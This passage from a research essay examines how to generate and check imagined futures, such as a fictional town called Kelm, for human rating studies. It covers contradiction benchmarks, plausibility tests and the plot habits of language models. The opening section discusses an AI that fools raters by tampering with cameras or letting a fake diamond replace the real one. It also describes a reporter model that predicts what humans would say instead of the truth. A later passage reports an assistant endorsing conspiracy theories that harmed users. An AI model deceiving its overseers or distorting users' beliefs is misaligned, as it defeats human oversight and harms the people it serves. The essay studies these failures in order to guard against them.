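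### When the picture is accurate and the facts are bad

A simulator can also mislead raters even when it correctly predicts everything they will see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a reward model learns from their judgments, and the system carries out the actions that score highest.

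Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video is accurate, but the camera would show the same thing in each case, so people rate the actions equally.

Extra cameras make this kind of deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that makes the footage from every camera misleading. Indicators and news reports in a simulated society have the same weakness. The unemployment rate can fall because a program has reclassified people without work as trainees. Newspapers can report that residents are content because the plan put someone in charge of the press. The simulation may include the reclassification and the control of the press even if the summary that raters read mentions neither.

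The report proposes questioning the predicting model directly. Developers would train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two ways of answering would pass this training. The model could translate its internal representation of the vault into human terms, or it could predict what a person watching the video would say. Both methods give the same answers in training and differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the model's answer.

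A later experiment is somewhat encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, could usually still recover the right answer, though the researchers already knew the answers to the questions they tested.

The problem is easier to solve for facts that a simulation records explicitly. An agent society's database shows how many people have no work, regardless of what the simulated newspapers report. Before rating, people could see answers from that database to a fixed list of questions, such as who can leave the town, who can change the rules and what happened to those who objected. The adviser should have no say in choosing the questions.

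### From purchases to societies

The television case was easy because a table showed whether the set had 8K, the customer found out soon after buying it, and the customer could recognise a bad result. Social futures may lack all three of these conditions.

Longer simulations cover more of what matters, but their errors accumulate. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to a judgment of the whole outcome as the simulation gets longer. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, a simulation of T years leaves out a share 0.97^T of everything that could matter, which is 74 per cent after 10 years and 40 per cent after 30. At the same discount rate, the formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the accuracy needed to guarantee that the simulator never ranks a plan above one that is better by more than a tenth of the maximum total score. Its probability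 for any event in the following year must be within about 0.3 percentage points of the truth. A less accurate simulator might still rank most plans correctly, but nobody could be sure which plans those were.

People may also fail to recognise a bad outcome, even a real one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a marked potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and in some cases lost money or ended relationships over them. Most of this second group still held the beliefs afterwards, so a rating in hindsight would not have revealed the harm. Similarly, praise from simulated residents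 is weak evidence that their town's government is good.

The calculation used for the flood story also applies to a decision about a plan. Raters score each outcome, and the chance that the plan leads to it comes from separate evidence. To keep the adviser from influencing the scores, raters should not learn who proposed the plan or what its supporters promised. The descriptions should also come from a generator with no stake in the plan, and some should show the plan failing.

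## Keeping a long future free of contradictions

A story that follows a plan over thirty years may run to thousands of words, which gives the generator many chances to contradict itself. For example, a story might be set in Kelm, an invented town where, in 2060, a program assigns every home. In the second chapter, any resident may refuse an assignment once a year. In the sixth, wardens move a family that has just refused one, and no character finds this odd. One rater might remember the right to refuse and rate the town as fairly free, while another remembers the wardens and rates it as coercive. The researcher may then conclude that the two raters have different values, when their ratings differ because they relied on contradictory parts of the story.

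Asking raters to report contradictions would not help much, because people miss most of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had a language model plant 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists studied the types of error beforehand but found at most 17 per cent of the contradictions. Haste may explain part of this, since they finished all 200 stories within two days, but paid raters also hurry.

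### Five types of contradiction

Li, Guo and colleagues sort contradictions into five types, which they divide further into 19 subtypes. In Kelm, the five might look like this:

- **Timeline and plot.** The council holds its first vote on the program in March, but in June a character is still waiting for the first vote.
- **Characterisation.** Ines spends a chapter appealing against her assignment, then tells a neighbour that she has never dealt with the program.
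- **World-building and setting.** Residents may refuse an assignment, but wardens move a family that refused.
- **Factual detail.** Kelm has 4,000 residents in one chapter and 9,000 in the next, although nobody has moved in.
- **Narrative and style.** Ines tells the story as "I", and halfway through a scene the narration starts calling her "she".

When people rate a society, contradictions about the world's rules probably distort their ratings the most, because the rules are a large part of what they are judging. A wrong population figure, by contrast, rarely changes anyone's opinion of a town.

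### How often models contradict themselves

The benchmark ConStory-Bench contains 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a minimal setup, as a prompt for an imagined future often would. The others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an end. Most models did worst with the minimal setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, made about 70 per cent more errors per word with it than when continuing a given opening.

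The checker, a language model called o4-mini, scans each story separately for each type of error, picks out suspicious passages and compares them in pairs to find contradictions. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their locations and explains the conflict, so a person can check the result without rereading the story.

The main score is the consistency error density, averaged over all of a model's stories:

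density = detected errors / (words / 10,000).

If errors fall independently, the chance that a text of n words contains at least one detected error is

1 − exp(−density × n / 10,000).

The table applies this formula to three models from 2025. The last column adjusts for errors the checker misses. The stories with planted errors contained 1,000 contradictions, and the checker reported 622, of which 550 were real. Multiplying each density by 1,000/622 gives a rough correction.

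| Model | Density | Chance of a detected error in 1,000 words | In 10,000 words | In 10,000 words, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 1% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 5% | 41% | 57% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.355 | 13% | 74% | 89% |

Errors are not fully independent, since stories with factual errors also tend to have errors of characterisation and world-building. This clustering leaves more stories with no errors, so the true chances of a story containing at least one are probably somewhat lower. The figures for Mistral at 10,000 words are extrapolated, because its stories averaged only 2,447 words.

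The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, so a 300-word future is almost always free of errors by this measure. Most errors were factual or concerned the timeline. World-building errors were rare, at about one in every 230,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the paper's four sample prompts include a dog on a diet and a pizza delivery in Alaska, and stories like these have few special rules to break.

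Contradictions also cluster around the middle of a story. For most of the subtypes with reported positions, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through and the conflicting passage 34 to 49 per cent. If both passages fell at random, the later one would come two thirds of the way through on average. Stories may introduce fewer new details towards the end, or the checker may list fewer errors from the later chapters.

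### Newer models and stricter checkers

More recent scores conflict. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker. When the models wrote directly from the prompt, the error density was 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.199 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.193 for GPT-5.4 and 0.067 for GPT-5.5. If each story were 10,000 words long, GPT-5.5's score would mean two or three detected errors across all 38 stories.

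Wan and Chen (2026, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the checker with a revised prompt and found 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, a still newer model. They note that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, so five conflicting dates of the same subtype count as one error. By that count, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4, about 80 times GPT-5.5's figure.

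The newer model is unlikely to be 80 times worse. The checker and its instructions probably explain most of the gap. In one trial on 20 stories, Wan and Chen told the checker to report only errors that came after a certain marker, but the stories contained no marker. The checker found about 38 per cent of the errors that the researchers confirmed by hand. Once they added the markers, it found about 91 per cent, with roughly the same share of false alarms.

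The stricter checker also overreports contradictions. When the researchers inserted pairs of statements that agreed with each other, it reported a contradiction of the type they were testing for in a quarter of cases. It also assigned a single planted contradiction to about four subtypes on average. Densities are therefore only useful for comparing generators judged by the same checker with the same prompt. The 11 per cent for GPT-5 is the chance that one checker flags a story, and the chance that the story contradicts itself may be much higher.

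Very long texts cause a further problem, because a checker doesn't list every error it could find. When the stories grew from 20,000 to 100,000 words, the number of reported contradictions rose only from 3.7 to 9.3 per story, so the density appeared to halve. Wan and Chen now have the checker read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. With this method it caught 119 of 120 planted contradictions, some between passages about 100,000 words apart. The planted contradictions were blatant, however, and the checker may still miss subtler ones.

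Some passages flagged as contradictory make sense in the story. In one contradiction that Li, Guo and colleagues give as an example, a narrator who lives under the ruins of an opera house later describes a night when it was full of people, which looks like a flashback. Stories about the future often include flashbacks to life before some great change, so a researcher should read the quoted passages before discarding anything.

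### Planning first

Having the model outline the story before drafting it may reduce contradictions, but the evidence for this is weak. The outline can set the town's laws, the main events and the ending.

Ma and colleagues compared direct writing with five systems that split the work into stages such as planning, role-playing the characters and drafting. All five had a higher error density than direct writing on all four models. With GPT-5.5, the researchers' own system, MUSE, had an error density of 2.117, compared with 0.067 for direct writing. However, MUSE improved scores for how well the stories met the request.

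Wan and Chen found that combining an outline with a running summary helped slightly. At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna's density fell from 8.0 to 6.7, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hardly changed.

One likely reason is that the model writes the outline before inventing most of the details. If chapter two adds that refusals must be in writing, the outline won't include that rule when the model writes chapter six. Splitting the work between several model calls makes this worse, because each call has access only to what the system passes to it.

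### Keeping a record of the world's facts

A written record can include details that the model invents along the way. In Wan and Chen's system, the model works through these steps for each chapter:

1. It receives the original prompt, the outline and the current record, but not the earlier chapters.
2. It searches or rereads earlier chapters if it needs an exact detail.
3. It writes the chapter and corrects any inconsistency it notices.
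4. It updates the record, replacing the entry for each character who has changed and adding events that may matter later. It also lists promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unanswered question, and removes those it has kept.

The researchers compared the record with a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. Rewriting a summary can drop or slightly change a detail, while an entry in the record stays the same until the model deliberately replaces it. At 100,000 words, the record reduced the density from 11.8 to 7.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 9.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well with either method.

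A record should also distinguish what is true from what a character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it while he is out. If the record stores only the key's current location, the model may write that Leo walks straight to the new hiding place. The paper's system stores the location and Leo's mistaken belief separately. In a story about Kelm, the same method could record both that the program can read residents' votes and that residents believe their votes are secret. Raters may care a great deal about that difference.

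In tests with GPT-5 on 200 ConStory-Bench stories, the density was 1.350 when the model had only an outline, a summary and the previous passage. It fell to 0.185 with the record, but it was almost as low, at 0.200, when the model had the whole story so far. Human readers also found nearly equal densities (0.095 with the record and 0.096 with the full text). So giving the model the full text may be enough for futures that fit in its context, as nearly anything a rater would read in one sitting does.

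A record would still be useful in a rating study, because the researcher can check a page of facts much faster than a story. Raters could also see the main rules as they read, so that they at least know which version of the world to judge.

### Checking and repairing each scene

*ConWriter*, a system from Li, Yang and colleagues (August 2026), checks each scene before it becomes part of the story. It keeps one record of what should never change, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' lasting traits, and another of what does change, including events, relationships, the time, and where people and things are.

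Suppose the next scene is the one in which Ines refuses a flat. ConWriter would handle it as follows:

1. **Retrieve.** It collects the relevant entries. Ines has received an assignment, and residents may refuse one a year.
2. **Set conditions.** Before the scene, Ines must still have her refusal for the year. Afterwards, she must have used it and still live in her old home. Nobody may move her by force. These conditions resemble the logical constraints that the planning program Polyscene places on events.
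3. **Draft.** The model writes the scene with these conditions in its prompt, along with reminders of mistakes it often makes.
4. **Check.** The system compares the draft with the conditions and both records. It also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, and gives risky scenes a more thorough check.
5. **Repair.** If the draft contains "The wardens carried her boxes to the new flat", the model rewrites that sentence and leaves the rest alone. The system then checks the scene again.
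6. **Record.** Once the scene passes, its events enter the changing record. If it still fails after a set number of attempts, the system leaves it out.

The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 prompts with three models, using o4-mini as the checker. These are the average densities:

| Minimum length | Direct writing | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.14 |
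| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.17 |

With 20 stories per model and length, a single error can change a score considerably. Qwen3.5-Plus improves by 79 per cent at the shortest length, but the printed averages imply one detected error in 20 stories both with and without ConWriter. The error density fell only because the error with ConWriter was in a story of about 14,000 words, while the one without it was in a story of about 3,000. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing, since the averages imply at least eight errors without ConWriter and one with it.

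In a further test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing any major part of the system made the stories worse. The density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing record, to 0.68 without the structured checks and to 0.55 without the uncertainty estimates.

In a separate comparison of token use, ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as direct writing. It also did not reliably finish with GPT-5 at the two longer lengths. When the checks found many problems, GPT-5 sometimes did not fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length.

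Automatic repair could remove abuses of power from stories about societies. ConStory-Bench's definition of a world-building error includes characters who break an established law without consequences. But real governments ignore their own laws, and a story in which wardens quietly override the right to refuse may be one that people most need to judge. A repair system using a similar definition could edit out the wardens' abuse, so raters would see a kinder town than the one the model first wrote.

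To prevent this, researchers could record law and practice as separate facts, such as that residents have a legal right to refuse and that wardens ignore it. The system would then flag a scene in which the wardens start respecting the right without explanation.

### Rules that nobody has lived under

Unfamiliar rules may well be harder for a model to follow than ordinary ones, because most of the text it has learned from describes a world with wages, landlords and shops. In a story about a town without money, a character may pay for coffee because characters in cafés usually do. However, a story has to state an unusual rule and may repeat it often, whereas it leaves ordinary rules, such as shops charging for coffee, unstated. The generator and the checker can therefore both refer to the unusual rule in the text.

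None of the five studies in this section compares invented rules with familiar ones, so their results give only indirect hints. In GPT-5.6 Luna's directly written stories, Wan and Chen's checker found 0.9 violations of the world's basic rules per 10,000 words. Their record has no separate place for these rules and didn't reliably reduce violations. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 50,000 words, the rate was 0.91 with the record and 0.86 with the rewritten summary, although the record roughly halved confusions of names. A record for an imagined society should therefore list the society's rules explicitly, as ConWriter's does.

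A model's uncertainty can be a warning sign of errors. Li, Guo and colleagues measured how widely two Qwen models spread their probability over possible next tokens, and found that the spread was 12 and 19 per cent greater in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. But a model may be quite confident when it falls back on familiar patterns. If that is common, uncertainty estimates would miss many of the errors that matter most in an unfamiliar world.

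It would not be difficult to test directly whether a generator breaks unfamiliar rules more often than familiar ones. Researchers could write pairs of prompts that differ in one rule, for example that shops close on Sundays or that they close at high tide, and compare how often the generator breaks each. Each prompt would state its rule once and include the same number of scenes in which somebody wants to buy something. People would need to count the violations in at least a sample of the stories, because an automated checker trained on similar text may also fail to flag a shop that is open at high tide.

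## Testing whether an unfamiliar future could happen

A story can be free of contradictions and still describe something that could not happen. For example, a story might describe a country in 2060 where every town sells more to the other towns than it buys from them. This is impossible because each sale by one town is a purchase by another, even though it sounds like good economic news. Conversely, some raters would find it absurd for a country's towns to fill most public offices by drawing lots, although ancient Athens did this for well over a century.

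### Plausible, likely and familiar

Scenario planners distinguish a plausible future, which could happen, from a likely one. A future can also be familiar to a particular person because it resembles what they have seen or read about. Some futures are familiar without being plausible, like the trading towns, and others are plausible but unfamiliar to most people, like government by lottery. Likelihood is a poor test of plausibility, because every added detail makes a future less probable. A story that gives the winner of an election, the turnout and the weather that day will almost certainly not come true in full, however ordinary it is. This is another reason for caution with ReQueST's realism weight, which favours whatever the generator assigns a high probability.

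Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for a different reason. Probabilities have to add up to 1 over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen in thirty years. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, supports the use of plausibility with a theory by the economist G. L. S. Shackle, which grades each outcome by how much it would surprise someone. Several rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, so the list doesn't have to be complete. But what surprises people depends on what they are used to, so the theory doesn't fully separate plausibility from familiarity. *Understanding “plausibility”* notes a lack of consensus on what plausibility means or how to measure it.

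A researcher might ask raters to score each future for plausibility, then drop every future that scores below a cutoff. Suppose a generator writes 100 futures. Eighty are conventional, and eight of those are impossible. Twenty are strange, and ten of those are impossible. If raters judge by familiarity alone, they might pass 90 per cent of the conventional futures and 30 per cent of the strange ones. The filter would then remove seven of the ten strange futures that could happen and keep about seven of the eight conventional ones that could not. It would still seem to work, because the share of impossible futures would fall from 18 to 13 per cent.

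Raters can also miss mistakes about facts they don't know. GPT-4's rewrites with the transparency law scored almost as high for plausibility as the original stories, although at least one got the law backwards.

### Workers and a model rate the same kind of scenario

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026) examines how AI agents could go wrong at work. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database. The model wrote up to five risks for each task, which produced 8,356 scenarios.

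Forty-five workers from ten occupations then rated scenarios about their own jobs. The researchers drew ten scenarios per occupation, and each worker rated all ten. The 450 ratings therefore cover about 100 distinct scenarios, or roughly 1 per cent of the total. A model rater from another company, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored all 8,356. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Question | Workers | Model rater |
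|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The model rated the scenarios as more plausible than the workers did, and much less original. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns from its training text. If so, its plausibility scores may partly measure familiarity too. The averages can't settle this, because one covers about 100 scenarios and the other thousands. A better test would compare the workers' and the model's ratings of the same 100 scenarios, and check whether those the model rated least original were also the ones it rated most plausible.

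Another possible explanation is that the workers knew things the scenarios left out. A nurse who knows that a colleague checks every prescription may find a prescribing error less plausible than a model does.

The gap in originality also shows that a scenario can be new to a nurse but routine for a model trained on much of the internet. In a study of human values, the nurse's view matters more because the purpose is to show people situations they have not considered. Picking scenarios by the model's originality scores would discard many that the workers found fairly new.

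Neither set of scores shows that the raters could recognise an impossible future. La Malfa and colleagues limited the number of risks per task partly to avoid highly speculative cases, so the collection probably contained few very strange ones. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave exactly the same score, but they agreed 98.9 per cent of the time on whether plausibility was positive, neutral or negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models that each rated a random 99 per cent of scenarios positive would agree about 98 per cent of the time by chance. A more informative check would be to plant some impossible scenarios, such as an agent misreading a test that the clinic never ran, and count how many each rater caught.

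*HypER* (2025) gives another reason to doubt model raters. Experts and a model both scored 15 machine-generated scientific hypotheses. Their rankings agreed moderately on clarity but hardly at all on feasibility, where the rank correlation was −0.08. With only 15 hypotheses, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The experts also gave higher feasibility scores than the model, whereas the workers had given lower plausibility scores, so researchers can't predict people's scores by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's.

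A model rater did better in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which describes a way to generate research directions that make sense but are unlikely to occur to scientists. The model agreed with individual experts on 68 per cent of comparisons between research reports, more often than two experts agreed with each other. But choosing the better of two reports is a different task from noticing that something could not happen.

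### Judging the premise separately

Ratings of strange futures depend on exactly what people are asked to rate. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents worked out the possible consequences of four AI products, and 170 experts rated the resulting risks. The products ranged from companion chatbots, which are already in wide use, to an app for arranging assisted dying that exists only as a concept. Average plausibility ranged from 3.73 for the assisted-dying app to 3.81 for a talking toy in beta testing.

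This seems to show that experts don't penalise unfamiliar futures when they judge whether a risk could plausibly follow from a product. The experts did not have to judge whether anyone would build the app or a government would allow it.

It makes sense to ask raters about a story's premise and its consequences separately. For the story about Kelm, a rater could first say whether a town might ever let a program assign its homes, then assume that it had and say whether the rest of the story could follow. Someone who doubts the premise may still give a useful answer about the consequences.

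Strange ideas don't always get lower plausibility scores. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), language-model agents played different people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as designers and regulators, and exchanged ideas about its risks. Their ideas were rated about 1.1 points more novel on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and no less plausible. Novelty was only weakly related to plausibility, but plausibility and likelihood tended to rise together, so the ratings may not have separated plausibility from likelihood very well. The result also may not apply to stranger futures, since a new risk from an existing chatbot is much less strange than a new kind of society.

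### Searching a formal model

In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues described Polyscene, a program that checks plausibility without using scores. An analyst gives it a formal model of a subject, which lists the actors and what each wants, the facts that can change, the events that can change them, and the conditions that must hold before each event can occur. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a chain and picks the facts that define an outcome. Polyscene then searches the permitted chains and returns one for each distinct outcome it can reach.

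In the oil example, the outcome depends on whether the cartel is still coordinated and whether the region is at war. One possible chain has four events:

1. War breaks out.
2. The importing country resupplies its ally, which it can do only during a war.
3. The cartel responds to the resupply with an embargo.
4. The cartel splits.

Each event is possible when it occurs, since the cartel is coordinated when it imposes the embargo and splits only later. But the chain ends with a divided cartel enforcing an embargo. The analyst prevents this with one constraint, which requires the cartel to be coordinated whenever an embargo is in force. Polyscene then rejects the four-event chain but accepts the first three events on their own. The analyst could instead forbid the split during an embargo, but would have to repeat that condition for every other event that could divide the cartel.

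Polyscene's rules for plausibility come mainly from research on programs that write stories. Each action an actor takes must serve the actor's aims, respond to an action directed at the actor, or lead to an action that does one of these. An event that no actor causes, such as the outbreak of war, must lead to a later action by someone. The results therefore depend on what the analyst wrote down. If the analyst did not record that the cartel wanted an embargo, Polyscene would reject the embargo as implausible.

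The rules also exclude some futures that could happen. Before the rules apply, the oil model permits 14 chains of up to three events, including one with no events. Ten of the 14 fail because their events are not connected. In one of the ten, war breaks out, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. Polyscene rejects this chain because nothing follows from the war. A war that has no effect on the oil trade may make a poor story, but it is possible. Polyscene's test therefore partly measures whether events form a coherent story.

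### The test against history

Abdelwahed and colleagues started Polyscene from the situation on 1 January 2021 and compared its results with the next five years. Their conflict model covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of event. A script estimated the relations between the countries, mainly from a week of news coverage. With a budget of five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes:

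| Wars in progress at the end | Fought by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Yes |
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Both |
| Iran–Ukraine | No |
| Russia–United States | No |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |
| Russia–United States and Iran–United States | Only Iran–United States |

Each of the three wars that actually broke out among these countries is the outcome of at least one scenario. None of the ten pairs of countries that stayed at peace in every scenario went to war in reality.

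A much simpler method, picking the pairs already marked as hostile or tense in the January 2021 data, would have done nearly as well. It selects seven of the 15 pairs, including all three that went to war. Polyscene narrowed these seven to five by leaving out Russia–Israel and China–United States. Dropping two of the seven at random would have kept all three warring pairs 29 per cent of the time.

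The exact combinations match real events less well. Each outcome specifies which of all 15 pairs are at war, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting whenever Iran exchanged strikes with Israel or the United States. Strictly, then, only one of the eight outcomes ever occurred, the one in which only Russia and Ukraine are at war. The chain leading to it is also odd, because Ukraine asks Iran for support even though the starting data mark Iran as hostile to Ukraine.

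A separate model covers disruptions to shipping. For a European manufacturer whose parts come through the Suez Canal, Polyscene found three possible outcomes, in which the canal closes, ships divert, or both. Both happened in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal. The researchers don't count this as a success because they had used the incident to set the thresholds for reading the traffic data. Polyscene also found that ships could divert from the Red Sea, as they began to do in December 2023. But in its chain of events they divert because the canal is blocked, when in fact they diverted because of attacks on ships.

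Polyscene missed the production stops of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because of delayed deliveries. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that a stop takes more than five events in their model. But even when allowed seven events, the program returned the same three outcomes. It also can't produce an event that the analyst left out. The model had no railway, so the program couldn't show the shipping company Maersk moving cargo across Panama by rail, as it did during a drought.

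Abdelwahed and colleagues present this as a retrospective reading, and none of it counts as a forecast. They took some precautions, such as starting from data recorded before 2021 and taking the shipping events from earlier research. But they chose the countries, the shipping routes and the budget when they could already know what had happened, and hindsight can unintentionally affect such choices. To make a real forecast, they would have to publish a model in advance, preferably with countries someone else had chosen, and wait to see what happened.

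The outcomes that did not occur are hard to interpret. A war between Russia and the United States may well have been possible in 2021, and its absence does not show that Polyscene was wrong to include it, because a set of plausible futures should contain some that never happen. But then only events that happened and were not listed can count against the program, and a program that listed every combination of wars would never miss one. A fair test would have to reward a list for being short as well as for being complete.

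### What each check can catch

Suppose that in another version of the Kelm story, the town abolishes rent in 2061 but the council keeps paying for repairs out of rent until 2070. Many raters with no special knowledge of housing would probably miss the contradiction, though an expert in housing finance might notice it. A program would certainly reject the story if its model required the council to have the money it spends.

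| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lay ratings | Behaviour that conflicts with everyday experience | Errors about law, money or technology that read smoothly |
| Expert review | A cause that could not produce the claimed effect | Effects outside the expert's field |
| Formal constraints | Any breach of a written rule, however long the chain | Events, motives and rules that nobody wrote down |

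Experts are especially useful when they explain their objections. Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven specialists about the generated risks. One doubted that griefbots, programs that imitate dead relatives, could cause a collapse of social cohesion. A low score alone would not have shown which causal link the specialist doubted. The specialists also added 19 risks, such as a child reporting abuse only to a talking toy. But they sometimes disagreed about which risks were systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely. For the assisted-dying app, one specialist accepted 58 per cent of the risks as systemic and another accepted 92 per cent.

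All of these checks become less reliable as the imagined world gets further from ours. Raters know how people behave in a world of jobs, landlords and elections. Experts know how existing institutions fail, but none has long experience studying towns where a program assigns the homes. A formal model doesn't avoid the problem, because the analyst still has to decide what the actors will want and which events can occur. For wars, Abdelwahed and colleagues could use an existing catalogue of events between states, but no such catalogue exists for a society in which machines do most of the work. Agreement among raters, experts and a formal model about such a society might only reflect shared assumptions from the same past.

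Showing that a distant future is impossible is often easier than showing that it is possible. A single sum that doesn't add up can rule a future out, while a lack of objections may only mean that nobody knows enough to object. Researchers should therefore not delete futures automatically because of low plausibility scores. They could ask anyone who rejects a future to name the first step that could not happen and explain why. If a rater says that a town's council can't spend rent it no longer collects, the story needs repair. If a rater says that people would never accept such a town, the rater may be expressing a dislike of the town rather than a belief about what is possible, so the researcher should keep the story and ask what people would object to.

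## Familiar plots, optimism and other habits of the generator

Thirty futures can each be consistent and plausible and still make a poor set to rate, because all thirty may have the same plot. Language models reuse a small number of names, settings and endings, and most of the endings are happy. Nearly all the research on these habits concerns ordinary fiction or simulated conversation, and only a few studies look at descriptions of the future.

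### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) prompted four models 5,000 times each to write a story, without specifying a topic. One was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The others were small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. Half mentioned a lighthouse. About a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common in these stories as in recent English novels. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

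To find out where the words came from, the researchers searched OLMo's training data. The words were rare in the web pages from which the model first learned to write. They were more common in the stories from later training, especially in the last two stages:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Learning from preferences between two answers | 6,876 | 8.0% |
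| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words are therefore concentrated in the data used to teach a model which answers are better. Even there, about nine stories in ten contain none of them, so the model isn't simply copying what it saw most often. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that much of the remaining fiction features copyrighted characters or adult content, which the model learns to avoid, leaving the lighthouse stories. They haven't tested this. They also counted words only in the preferred story of each pair, so it is unclear whether lighthouse stories tend to be preferred to the stories they are paired with.

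*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises other research which also found that models keep most of their variety while they imitate examples and lose it when they learn from preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that people comparing answers tend to favour the more conventional one even when both are equally correct. Even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers. A reward model trained on ratings of futures is likely to have the same bias.

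### The same plot in different words

A researcher can replace the name Elias in seconds, but repeated plots are harder to spot and do more harm. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times, and the policeman never did anything similar. In 50 versions he sends the man down the second street on the left, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

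Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score for how unusual each part of a story is. They cut the story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each break, a model writes 20 alternative continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks how many of the continuations contain an event like the one in a given later segment. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations written after segment j that contain the event in segment i, then

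score of segment i = Σ w^j × (−ln p(i, j)) / Σ w^j,

where j runs from 1 to i − 1 and w is 0.9. Rare events get high scores. The weights make early continuations count for more, because an event that the model produces from the opening lines alone is especially predictable.

Suppose the third segment of a story is a town festival. A festival occurs in 50 per cent of the continuations written after the first segment and in 80 per cent of those written after the second. The festival's score is (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.81 × 0.22) / 1.71, or about 0.5. If the shares were 5 and 10 per cent, the score would be about 2.7.

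Across 100 stories and plot summaries, human writing scored well above that of GPT-4 and Llama 3. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a model's own story is bound to be more predictable to that model than someone else's. But the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points when the researchers scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, because the two models were using much the same plots. The gap between Llama 3 and the human writers was more than 6 points.

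Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten newer models with stories by people. The researchers took 44 prompts from a forum where amateurs write stories to order, along with two popular human stories for each prompt, and had each model write two stories per prompt. A judge then read three stories from the same prompt and decided which of two had a plot closer to the third. In a sample of 100 cases, two people agreed 86 per cent of the time. To judge all 53,240 cases, the researchers used a program that compares summaries of themes, actions and outcomes. Its choices matched people's 82 per cent of the time.

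When one candidate came from the same model as the reference story, the program picked it in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for most models. When the reference and only one candidate were by people, it picked the human candidate just 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So a person's story usually resembled a model's version more than it resembled another person's. Thennal and Hatzel interpret this to mean that the strongest models write something like an average of human stories. Each story is close to what a person might write, but the set lacks the range that a group of people would produce.

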